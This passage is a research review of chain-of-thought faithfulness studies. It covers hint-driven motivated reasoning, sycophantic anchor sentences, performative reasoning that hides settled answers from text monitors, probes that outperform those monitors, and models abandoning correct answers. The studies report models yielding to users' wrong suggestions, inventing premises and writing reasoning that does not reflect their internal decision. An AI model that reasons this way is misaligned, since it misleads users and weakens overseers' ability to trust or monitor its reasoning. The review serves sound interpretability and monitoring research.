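Occasionally a model switches to a third option, which fits none of the groups. Resistance is easy to spot because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned responses can look the same because the model argues for the hinted option in both. Distinguishing them requires the run without a hint.

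This sorting doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the model had chosen Uranus without a hint, and a hint then made it switch to Saturn, the right answer, its reasoning would also count as motivated. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) built a test set from such cases, using hints that gave the right answer to questions the model had got wrong. Detecting motivated reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model abandoned a correct answer.

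Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen-3-8B in its reasoning mode, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on questions from four benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They used three types of hint. A sycophancy hint attributed the hinted answer to an expert. A consistency hint made it look as if the model had already given that answer, then asked it to explain. A metadata hint put the answer in a machine-readable tag labelled as the correct choice.

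Consistency hints changed the most answers and metadata hints the fewest. The models changed their answers least often on algebra, where they could check an option by calculating, and more often on everyday knowledge.

### Probes compared with a reader of the text

To detect motivated reasoning, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a non-linear probe called a Recursive Feature Machine, which repeatedly estimates which directions in the hidden states matter most for its task and gives them more weight. They applied the probe just before the reasoning began and again at its end. For expert and metadata hints, they left out responses whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

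For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the full text, including the hint, and asked whether the hint had determined the answer. The probe distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well before any reasoning was written as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it. At the end of the reasoning, the probe did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrower one for Llama.

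The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled examples from the same model, benchmark and type of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. A larger model, or one given such examples, might have found more in the text.

In a harder test, the probe had to use hidden states from before the reasoning to separate motivated responses from both aligned and resistant ones. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, so those states already contained some information about whether the model would switch, but not necessarily the answer it would switch from.

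A probe could do well without any information about which answer the model abandoned, just by detecting how easily hints change the model's answer to a question. Suppose that a model ignores every hint on half of its four-option questions and follows every hint on the other half. With one hint for each option, each question where the model ignores hints gives one aligned response and three resistant ones, and each question where it follows them gives one aligned response and three motivated ones. A probe that detected only which kind of question it was would have an AUROC of 0.90 on the harder test and 0.75 on distinguishing motivated from aligned responses.

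### Recovering the hint along the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option. At the end of the reasoning, these were over 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma in all settings, compared with 20–25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for Llama. The probes also did well when the model had not followed the hint, so they were not just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

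Mirtaheri and Belkin show the probe's accuracy throughout the reasoning in only one case, Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint. At layer 20, the probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time when the reasoning began. Its accuracy fell to nearly 25%, the rate for guessing, towards the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. They interpret this as the model returning to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

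The dip does not show that the hint had stopped influencing the model. The hint stays in the prompt, where attention can reach it at any point, and the hidden state mid-sentence may mostly contain what the model needs for the next few words.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found traces of a hint at several stages of the reasoning. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, then applied the logit lens to the outputs of attention layers in responses that never mentioned the professor. Words from the hint appeared near the word "answer", but also near "however" and at the start of numbered steps. This suggests that the model was still drawing on the hint before the end of its reasoning, but doesn't establish that the hint affected those steps.

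### Whether the displaced answer is still there

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether the answer a model would have given without a hint can still be decoded while the model reasons towards the hinted one. The closest is the experiment by Joswin and colleagues in the previous section, but their models answered without reasoning, and they could not determine from their probes whether the models retained the right answer after the hint.

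*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a later paper, also looked for the hint's influence. It labelled responses by comparing the probability of the suggested answer with and without the hint, then trained a probe to predict those labels. The probe can flag suspicious answers but can't provide better ones.

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, came at the problem from the side of truth. They first asked models neutrally whether an answer was correct, and used the hidden states to find a truth direction. Then they had a user assert a wrong answer and asked the model to explain whether the user was right. Their measure is

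$$H = T - F$$

where $T$ is how far the hidden state on the neutral prompt for the right answer lies along the truth direction, and $F$ is the same measure averaged over the explanation. Both are rescaled so that they are comparable. A high $H$ means that the model looked truthful when asked neutrally and less so when explaining itself under pressure.

$H$ detected agreement with the user with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma-2B, 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even a perfect score would not show that the model retained the right answer, because $T$ comes from a separate conversation without pressure. Like an unhinted answer, $T$ shows what the model could recognise in other circumstances.

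A direct test would train a probe on hidden states from hinted runs to predict the answer the model gives without the hint, using only questions where the model switched to the hinted answer. With four options and the hinted one excluded, guessing would be right a third of the time. Researchers would also have to check that the probe had not learned to solve the questions itself from information about their wording in the hidden states.

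### Answers decodable before the reasoning starts

A model may settle on an answer early even without a hint. In one example from *MicroLens* (2026), the logit lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

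They recorded the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They then took the average state for questions the model went on to answer "yes", subtracted the average for those it answered "no", and used the resulting direction $w$ as a probe. The probe predicted the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

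None of those 14 was on the logic task, where reasoning helped the models most. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, are below. All figures except the AUROC are percentages.

| | Anachronisms | Logic | Social | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUROC before reasoning | 0.999 | 0.878 | 0.996 | 0.956 |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 87.4 | 65.4 | 89.8 | 77.8 |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 87.8 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
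| Answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning | 2 | 20 | 0 | 52 |
| Answers changed when misleading reasoning replaced it | 70 | 38 | 18 | 54 |

The last two rows come from 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly. On anachronisms, the model hardly needed its reasoning, yet it changed 70% of its answers when Cox and colleagues replaced that reasoning with a version that supported the opposite answer. This suggests the early answer was more like a default than a firm decision. On sports, the probe predicted the answer well, but more than half of the answers changed when the reasoning was missing. So a final answer can be highly predictable at the start and still depend on the reasoning that follows.

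### Steering the model towards a wrong answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. The abstract under the paper's original title, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that this flipped more than half of the answers.

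On a yes-or-no task, though, a model that had broken down and was guessing would also change about half of its answers. Strong pushes along random directions of the same length came close to that rate. The better evidence is that the probe's direction always flipped more answers than random directions, most clearly in the two largest models.

Steered models wrote reasoning that went wrong in two ways. Sometimes they invented a premise. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible, but when steered towards "yes" it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Its conclusion would follow if the premise were true.

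In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and had to judge the statement "Limes is the cheapest." Under steering, it repeated that limes are the cheapest but concluded that the statement was implausible. The text contained the information needed for the right answer, so a reader could have corrected the answer without looking at any hidden states.

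In a random sample of 200 steered responses, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, 47 as having only a false premise, 40 as having only a conclusion that did not follow, and five as having neither fault. When it classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

Misleading hints can also lead models to invent premises. Joswin and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B about a newborn whose nappies smelled of caramel. Without a hint, the model attributed the smell to maple syrup urine disease and recommended thiamine, the right answer. When a physician's hint pointed to a treatment for phenylketonuria, the model wrote that the smell suggested that disease.

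The steering evidence has two limits. Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing directly on the words "yes" and "no". That could explain the limes example even if the model had not decided early. The results also carried over poorly to GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Its probes exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed barely more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models work out more of the answer in the reasoning itself.

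### How much the written reasoning contributes

If a hint fixed the answer at the start, the reasoning would have no effect on the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving reasoning generated with a hint into a prompt without one. They used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's wrong hint made the model give the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they selected one response that followed the hint without mentioning it.

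They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that response, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100 times from each point. The more of the hinted reasoning it received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which a hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall. One of those choices is whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

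Zaman and Srivastava separated the hint's effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning from the unhinted run. To measure the indirect effect, they left out the hint and inserted the reasoning written under its influence. In three models of three to eight billion parameters, both parts contributed to the effect of a professor's hint, even though the reasoning never mentioned it. The effect of a metadata hint was mostly direct, while a hint that marked the suggested option with black squares worked mostly through the reasoning.

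The inserted reasoning made the hinted answer more likely and the other options less likely. In several cases, it lowered the other options' probability more than the hint did directly. The answer the model would otherwise have given may therefore become less likely during the reasoning, as the model writes arguments against it or leaves out arguments for it.

Restoring the original reasoning can reverse the change. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested three newer models that work with images, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2. When a model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a visual maths problem, the experiment replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, but left the user's claim in place. This recovered 79.2% of the right answers, including nearly all of Gemini's and Grok's but only half of GPT's. The restored text contained the solution,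 so the result shows that the models relied on that text, but not that they had kept the solution internally.

These results are compatible with the finding that probes can predict motivated reasoning in advance. Before the model writes its first word, a hint can already make it more likely to switch answers, and the reasoning can then increase that likelihood further.

### Sentences that tip the model towards the user

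Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for individual sentences that move a reasoning model towards a user's wrong answer. A bare suggestion rarely worked, so the users first talked about their worries or personal circumstances, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and kept only questions that a model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts without pressure.

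To measure a sentence's importance, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = \text{share correct before } s_k - \text{share correct after } s_k$$

If the model reaches the right answer in 16 of 20 attempts before a sentence and 5 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

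In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the responses that agreed with the user contained at least one strong anchor. Sycophantic anchors were most common 5–15% of the way through the reasoning. Duszenko describes them as committing the model to the user's answer, but in some responses the model must have moved back towards the right answer after an anchor. The 509 responses contained 1,462 sycophantic anchors, an average of nearly three per response, and the share of correct completions can fall by 50 percentage points at most twice unless it recovers in between.

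Linear probes were 74–85% accurate at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from sentences that had moved the model towards the right answer. Probes for sycophancy were 73–78% accurate at the anchor, but only 55–68% accurate at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning, which agrees with the gradual effect that Macar and colleagues found.

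Some of this signal is visible in the text. With a lower threshold of 0.2 for anchors, a classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probe for the two Qwen-based models. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the classifier did better, at 75.9% against 67.2%. The probe was clearly better only for the Llama-based model, at 91.9% against 76.7%.

### What the ratio says about a preference for the truth

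Duszenko also tracked how strongly a model favoured the right answer over the user's. At the end of every sentence, Duszenko appended "the answer is:" followed by each option in turn and measured its probability. This is a form of forced answering, and it gives the ratio

$$r = \log \frac{P(\text{right answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})}$$

A positive $r$ means that the model currently favours the right answer, and a negative one means that it favours the user's.

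In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked which geological events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. After four sentences of reasoning, $r$ was +5.4, meaning the right answer was about 220 times as probable as the suggested one. In the fifth sentence, the model mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves. $r$ then fell to −2.4, meaning the suggested answer was 11 times as probable as the right one.

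This is good evidence of an override between tokens. The model then wrote that earthquakes and volcanoes "are definitely related", which raised $r$ by 2.4 and brought the two answers level again. The right answer had remained available to the model, although the question and the earlier reasoning were also still in its context.

Duszenko then trained a linear model and a small neural network to predict $r$ from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. The linear model explained 14–46% of the variation in $r$ (measured by R²), and the neural network explained 48–74%. Predictions were best for the Llama-based model and worst for the smallest Qwen-based one. So the hidden states contain substantial information about how far the model currently leans towards the user.

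That is different from a second, hidden preference for the truth. The ratio comes from the model's own output probabilities, so when it is negative, the model would give the user's answer if it had to choose between the two. The ratio also doesn't show how probable either answer is overall. An $r$ of 2.3 could mean 60% against 6%, or 6% against 0.6% with most of the probability on a third option.

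Duszenko suggests that agreeing with the user requires a model to suppress what it knows, and that this is why sycophantic anchors are easier to detect than sentences that lead to the right answer. The predictions of $r$ can't test that idea because their target is the model's current preference. When the model prefers the user's answer, a predictor that still pointed to the right answer would count as mistaken.

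## Reasoning that reaches the right answer and then leaves it

A model can abandon a right answer while reasoning, without any user or hint pushing it towards a wrong one. To detect this, researchers have to track which answer the model favours at each point, and the text often contains no clue until late. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). It used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

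### Tracking an answer through the reasoning

Boppana and colleagues first trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its hidden states up to a given point in its reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a linear probe that reads one token at a time predicted R1's final answer only 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions in the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. As with the probes for hinted options, a hidden state from the middle of a sentence may contain little about the answer.

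An attention probe gets round this by looking back at earlier tokens. It gives every token so far a weight, averages their hidden states accordingly, and predicts the answer from the average. In its simplest form:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_t a_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$, and $W$ turns the weighted average into probabilities for A, B, C and D. Boppana and colleagues trained these probes on reasoning cut off at random points, so they work at any stage. The best one was right 87.98% of the time.

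The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a similar failure of single-token probes. On questions with two options, probes for the true answer in Gemma 3 27B stayed near 50% accuracy until about the last 40 tokens of the reasoning, which averaged 260 tokens. The post concludes that the model computes its answer mainly at the end. But the information may have been present earlier, spread over many tokens, and the post suggests trying probes with attention.

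An attention probe might also combine clues that the model has not yet combined. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. That test can't rule it out, because no probe, however powerful, could learn to predict real answers from unrelated labels.

Forced answering is a better check, since the model itself supplies the answer. For each forced answer, Boppana and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four letters. They also gave the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the reasoning favored. They told the monitor not to solve the question on its own and to reply "N/A" if the text favored no option.

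### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, but R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

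Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer and the text does not reveal it. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. Suppose that over the whole reasoning the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 45% to 95%. The average slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so the performativity rate is 0.40. The measured rates were:

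| | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares how quickly the probe and the monitor improved, so 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the questions or text was performative. A rate of 0.012 means that the two improved at about the same pace, not that the monitor was as accurate as the probe. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much sharper in R1 than in GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions was still about half its rate on easy ones. The instruction to avoid guessing probably delayed the monitor's answers, but it applied to both sets of questions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

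Smaller models seemed to need their reasoning more. On MMLU-Redux, the attention probes' average accuracy rose from 55% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to 73% in a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% in R1. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds that "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model.

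### Whether backtracking is genuine

R1 changed course less often in responses where it seemed internally certain throughout. If a model writes "wait" or "actually" despite such certainty, those changes of course are performative too. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where R1's text backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. They classed a response as highly confident if the probe gave its answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end, and 215 of 522 responses on MMLU-Redux met this threshold. These responses averaged 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The rates for backtracking alone were 0.001 and 0.003.

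GPT-OSS showed the same pattern, with 0.053 changes of course per step in highly confident responses and 0.096 in the rest. This suggests that changes of course usually reflect real uncertainty. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, since R1's highly confident responses still contained almost half as many per step as the rest.

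It is less clear when reconsiderations occur relative to changes in the model's favoured answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for 20-percentage-point shifts in the probability of the probe's top answer and checked whether the reasoning changed course within ten steps. In R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift. They found no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the text tended to change course before the shifts. The results also depended on the window and the threshold, so "wait" does not reliably mark the moment when a model's favoured answer changes.

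### Predicting the final answer or the true one

The attention probes learned to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. If R1 is going to answer wrongly, a perfect probe would predict the wrong option from the start, even while the model favoured the right one. These probes therefore can't show by themselves that a model retained the correct answer. Forced answering avoids this problem because researchers can compare each forced answer with the correct one.

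The probe can also be highly confident part-way through in a wrong answer that the model later corrects. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in the option that fits Python 2 had risen to 90%. At step 38, R1's reasoning text raised the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer as the final one. If R1 often abandoned right answers after the probe had reached that confidence, stopping early should have raised accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, accuracy fell to 96.7% of its original level. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 100.8% of the original, a difference of about one question. Either R1 rarely abandons such answers, or the corrections it missed by stopping early and the probe's mistakes cancelled out the gain from keeping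 them.

### Text that continues after the answer has settled

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* used the logit lens to measure the probability of the correct answer's token after each step of reasoning, and treated a probability above 0.3 as commitment to that answer. It then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches it detected, the lens probability hardly changed during the step. The paper calls these steps "confabulated" and interprets them as text written after the model had settled on its answer.

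The stated definition is looser than that interpretation. A step could also qualify if the probability stayed low and the correct answer had already appeared in the text, perhaps as one of the options being discussed. The paper's detector of early commitment did not trigger for 85% of these events.

The paper's tests on the text itself give stronger evidence. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Much of this text therefore contributed little to the answer.

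Most of this evidence concerns models that kept an answer, not ones that abandoned it. In 314 responses the paper examined, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step. On ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 answered 98.3% correctly, even though the lens, an internal measure, agreed with the text on only 32.9% of steps. A mismatch between the two is therefore not a sign that the answer is wrong.

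### Answers that are not there before the reasoning

A model can't abandon an answer before working it out, and on problems with several steps, working it out may take most of the reasoning. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think* with arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" All problems of one type had the same layout, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000.

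In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes recovered B, which takes one addition, 99.7% of the time before the reasoning began. They recovered A, which takes two additions, only 54.7% of the time before the reasoning and 100% of the time during it. When an answer took three additions, they recovered it 25.1% of the time before the reasoning. Results were similar in other models, where the probes succeeded on the two-step problem 39.6% to 72.5% of the time before the reasoning.

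Even these figures may overstate how often the model had already solved the problem. Every value was a single digit, and the numbers in the equations limit the possible values of A, so a probe could beat the 10% expected from random guessing before the model had worked out the answer.

The models also computed values they did not need. When Kudo and colleagues added an irrelevant "C = 4 + 5", probes recovered C 99.1% of the time before the reasoning began. Activation patching showed that values computed early affected the final answer, though somewhat indirectly. If a model gets its second addition wrong, its earlier hidden states may therefore contain the right value of B, but probably not the right final answer.

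### How often right answers get lost

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured how often three Qwen3 models and two sizes of GPT-OSS lost a correct answer while reasoning. They cut each response at every tenth of its length and forced an answer at each cut, using the probabilities of the option letters. The models were right with no reasoning and wrong after all of it on 7–11% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 4–5% of questions from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Far more answers went from wrong to right, and overall accuracy rose by 18 to 33 points.

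Luck could account for most of these losses. The models' final answers were wrong on 27–51% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. If the models had guessed blindly on those questions when answering without reasoning, they would have gotten a quarter of them right, or 7–13% of all questions. The same calculation for MMLU-Pro gives 2–4%, slightly less than the observed rate.

Formatting also caused some losses. Qwen3-8B often put its answer in a LaTeX box inside its reasoning, which biased the forced answer towards "A" and lowered accuracy over the last tenth of the response. Ballon and colleagues compared only the start and end of the reasoning, so their loss rates leave out correct answers that a model reached midway and then abandoned.

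*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applied the method of Ballon and colleagues to Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, and counted responses that favoured the right answer at some checkpoint but ended wrong. It also reports a stricter subset of these, which it calls normalised loss. Part of the motivation was that Claude Opus 4.8 passes fewer of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro at its maximum thinking setting than at the next one down.

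| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,000 | 198 | 1,198 |
| Answer loss | 12.2% | 28.8% | 14.9% |
| Normalised loss | 3.7% | 7.6% | 4.3% |

The post proposes that the model sometimes enters a state of "fragile correctness", in which it favours the right answer but further reasoning can move it away. When the author reran the questions from the full answer-loss group, the model lost the right answer again 46.8% of the time, much more often than on questions where it had originally finished with the right answer or been wrong throughout. In about a quarter of the reruns, it gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 before losing it.

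### Passing through the right answer by luck

As the post acknowledges, a model that is only guessing will sometimes land on the right option before moving to a wrong one. With $k$ options and $n$ independent guesses before the final answer, the chance that at least one guess is right is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

Three random guesses will include the right answer at least once 58% of the time with four options and 27% of the time with ten. For guessing to explain all of Gemma's losses, the model would have had to guess three times and then end up wrong on about half of the GPQA-Diamond questions and 45% of the MMLU-Pro ones, which seems like a lot. But with nine guesses, one for each checkpoint from 10% to 90%, the required shares drop to 31% and 20%. A model may also have narrowed the options to the right one and a tempting wrong one, in which case three guesses would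 include the right one 87.5% of the time. However, a model's successive answers are not independent, and a model that tends to stay with its first choice will try fewer options.

Guessing could also explain much of the rerun result. Suppose that each time a model attempts a particular four-option question, it makes three random guesses in its reasoning and a fourth as its final answer. It will guess right during its reasoning but give a wrong final answer in 0.75 × 0.58 = 43% of attempts, close to the observed 46.8%. With ten options, the rate falls to 24%, and the model would need about seven guesses before its final one to reach 46.8%. A high rate on reruns may therefore mainly reflect how hard the questions are for Gemma.

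The losses above 0.9 are harder to dismiss, because a guess should come with lower confidence. But confidence is an imperfect guide. Ballon and colleagues found that their models' confidence in both right and wrong answers rose as reasoning went on, and by the end it differed little between the two.

How long the model favours the right answer may be more informative. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per response. To discount these brief flips, they accepted a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences. Applying the same rule to Gemma would help separate answers the model favoured for longer from those it favoured only briefly.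 Checkpoints at every tenth of the response can't make that distinction.

### Resampling from the checkpoint

A commenter on the Gemma post suggested testing this more directly by keeping the reasoning up to the point where the model had the right answer, removing the prompt that forced it to answer, and letting it continue many times. If most continuations ended wrong, that would be evidence that the state was fragile. The author liked the idea but doubted it would add much to the reruns, because most continuations would probably also end wrong if the model had reached the right answer by guessing.

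The objection is sound, but researchers could help answer it by also resampling from shortly before the checkpoint. Most of the new attempts should reach the right answer again if the model had worked it out, but only about a quarter should if it had guessed among four options.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had already used this kind of resampling on competition mathematics in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. They define the potential of partly written reasoning as the probability that the model will finish with the right answer from there, and estimate it from 128 continuations. Among responses that ended correctly, the potential dropped sharply in 18% of those from Qwen3-32B and 41% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, where the model had begun to go wrong and then recovered. In other responses, the potential stayed near zero until a late jump, which they attribute almost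 entirely to lucky guesses.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, resampled wrong responses to hard maths problems from Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. They had the models continue from many points in their reasoning, usually eight or sixteen times from each point. They considered a right answer out of reach once the success rate had fallen to 10% or less and stayed there for the rest of the response. A sign error might cause such a drop if the model based the rest of its reasoning on it.

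In more than half of the wrong responses, the right answer was out of reach from the start. In the next most common kind, it went out of reach later, typically 70–75% of the way through the response. Even in these, the chance of success just before that point was usually low, although in some it was still above 25%. So most of the wrong answers in this experiment did not come from abandoning a solution the model could reliably finish. However, a model could favour the right answer at a given point and still usually go wrong from there, so a low chance of success does not rule out such a preference.

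### Foreseeing the loss and stopping early

If hidden states showed that the model was about to abandon a right answer, the software could stop the reasoning in time. The Gemma post describes four linear probes trained on 13,500 checkpoints from 1,500 responses. The first predicted whether the answer would change at all, the second whether it would change to a wrong one, and the third whether the model would lose a right answer it currently favoured. The fourth predicted whether the current answer was correct, as in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025).

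The probe for any change was the most accurate but the least useful for stopping, since many changes are corrections. Stopping when the loss probe predicted a loss worked best, raising accuracy by at most 5.2% on questions with answer loss and 8.3% on those in the stricter group. If these are percentage points, a gain of 5.2 on the 14.9% of questions with answer loss would raise accuracy on the full set by about 0.8 points. Stopping could also lower accuracy on the other questions by cutting off reasoning that would have corrected a mistake. The author thinks the probes may have had too few examples, since only 1,085 of the 13,500 checkpoints came before a loss.

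A loss probe might also succeed just by recognising hard questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits a probe's AUROC into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The first part compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, and the second compares attempts at different questions. Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. If each question appears only once, $\lambda$ is zero, and a probe can do well by detecting difficulty alone. On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty measure that ignored the response being judged predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that reads the first few tokens of the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all responses but 0.496 between attempts at the same question,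 no better than guessing.

The Gemma data would allow the same check, because the author ran each question ten times. A probe that detects fragile correctness should distinguish attempts that will lose the right answer from attempts at the same question that will keep it.

Finding the exact step where reasoning goes wrong has proved harder still. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to identify the step after which the model could no longer reach the right answer. In ten training runs on the smaller model, the probe never did better than a rule that always picked a point a fixed fraction of the way through the response. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule in one of two settings, so the hidden states may contain some information about where the answer was lost. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that their labels, based on only a few continuations from each point, were too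 noisy for a single probe to reveal that information.

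## Wrong reasoning whose hidden states signal the error or contain the solution

Hidden states might show that reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, even when researchers can't find the step where it did. In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a model had to work out how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give five litres a day. It correctly wrote that the daily total is 260 litres, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800. When asked, the model rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but a probe on its hidden states put the probability of an error at 93%.

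Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors. The claim that the model still has the right answer, 1,820, is separate, because its hidden states could signal that 7,800 is wrong without containing the correct number. They could also contain 1,820 without marking 7,800 as a mistake.

### A probe for wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues had nine models solve problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths questions, in numbered steps. Using 100 problems, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state of each solution's last token to predict whether the answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was about 0.95. Measuring agreement among five sampled solutions gave 0.82, contrast-consistent search gave 0.72, and the model's stated confidence gave 0.67.

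Results for the other models varied a good deal:

| | Problems solved (%) | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39 | 0.94 | – |
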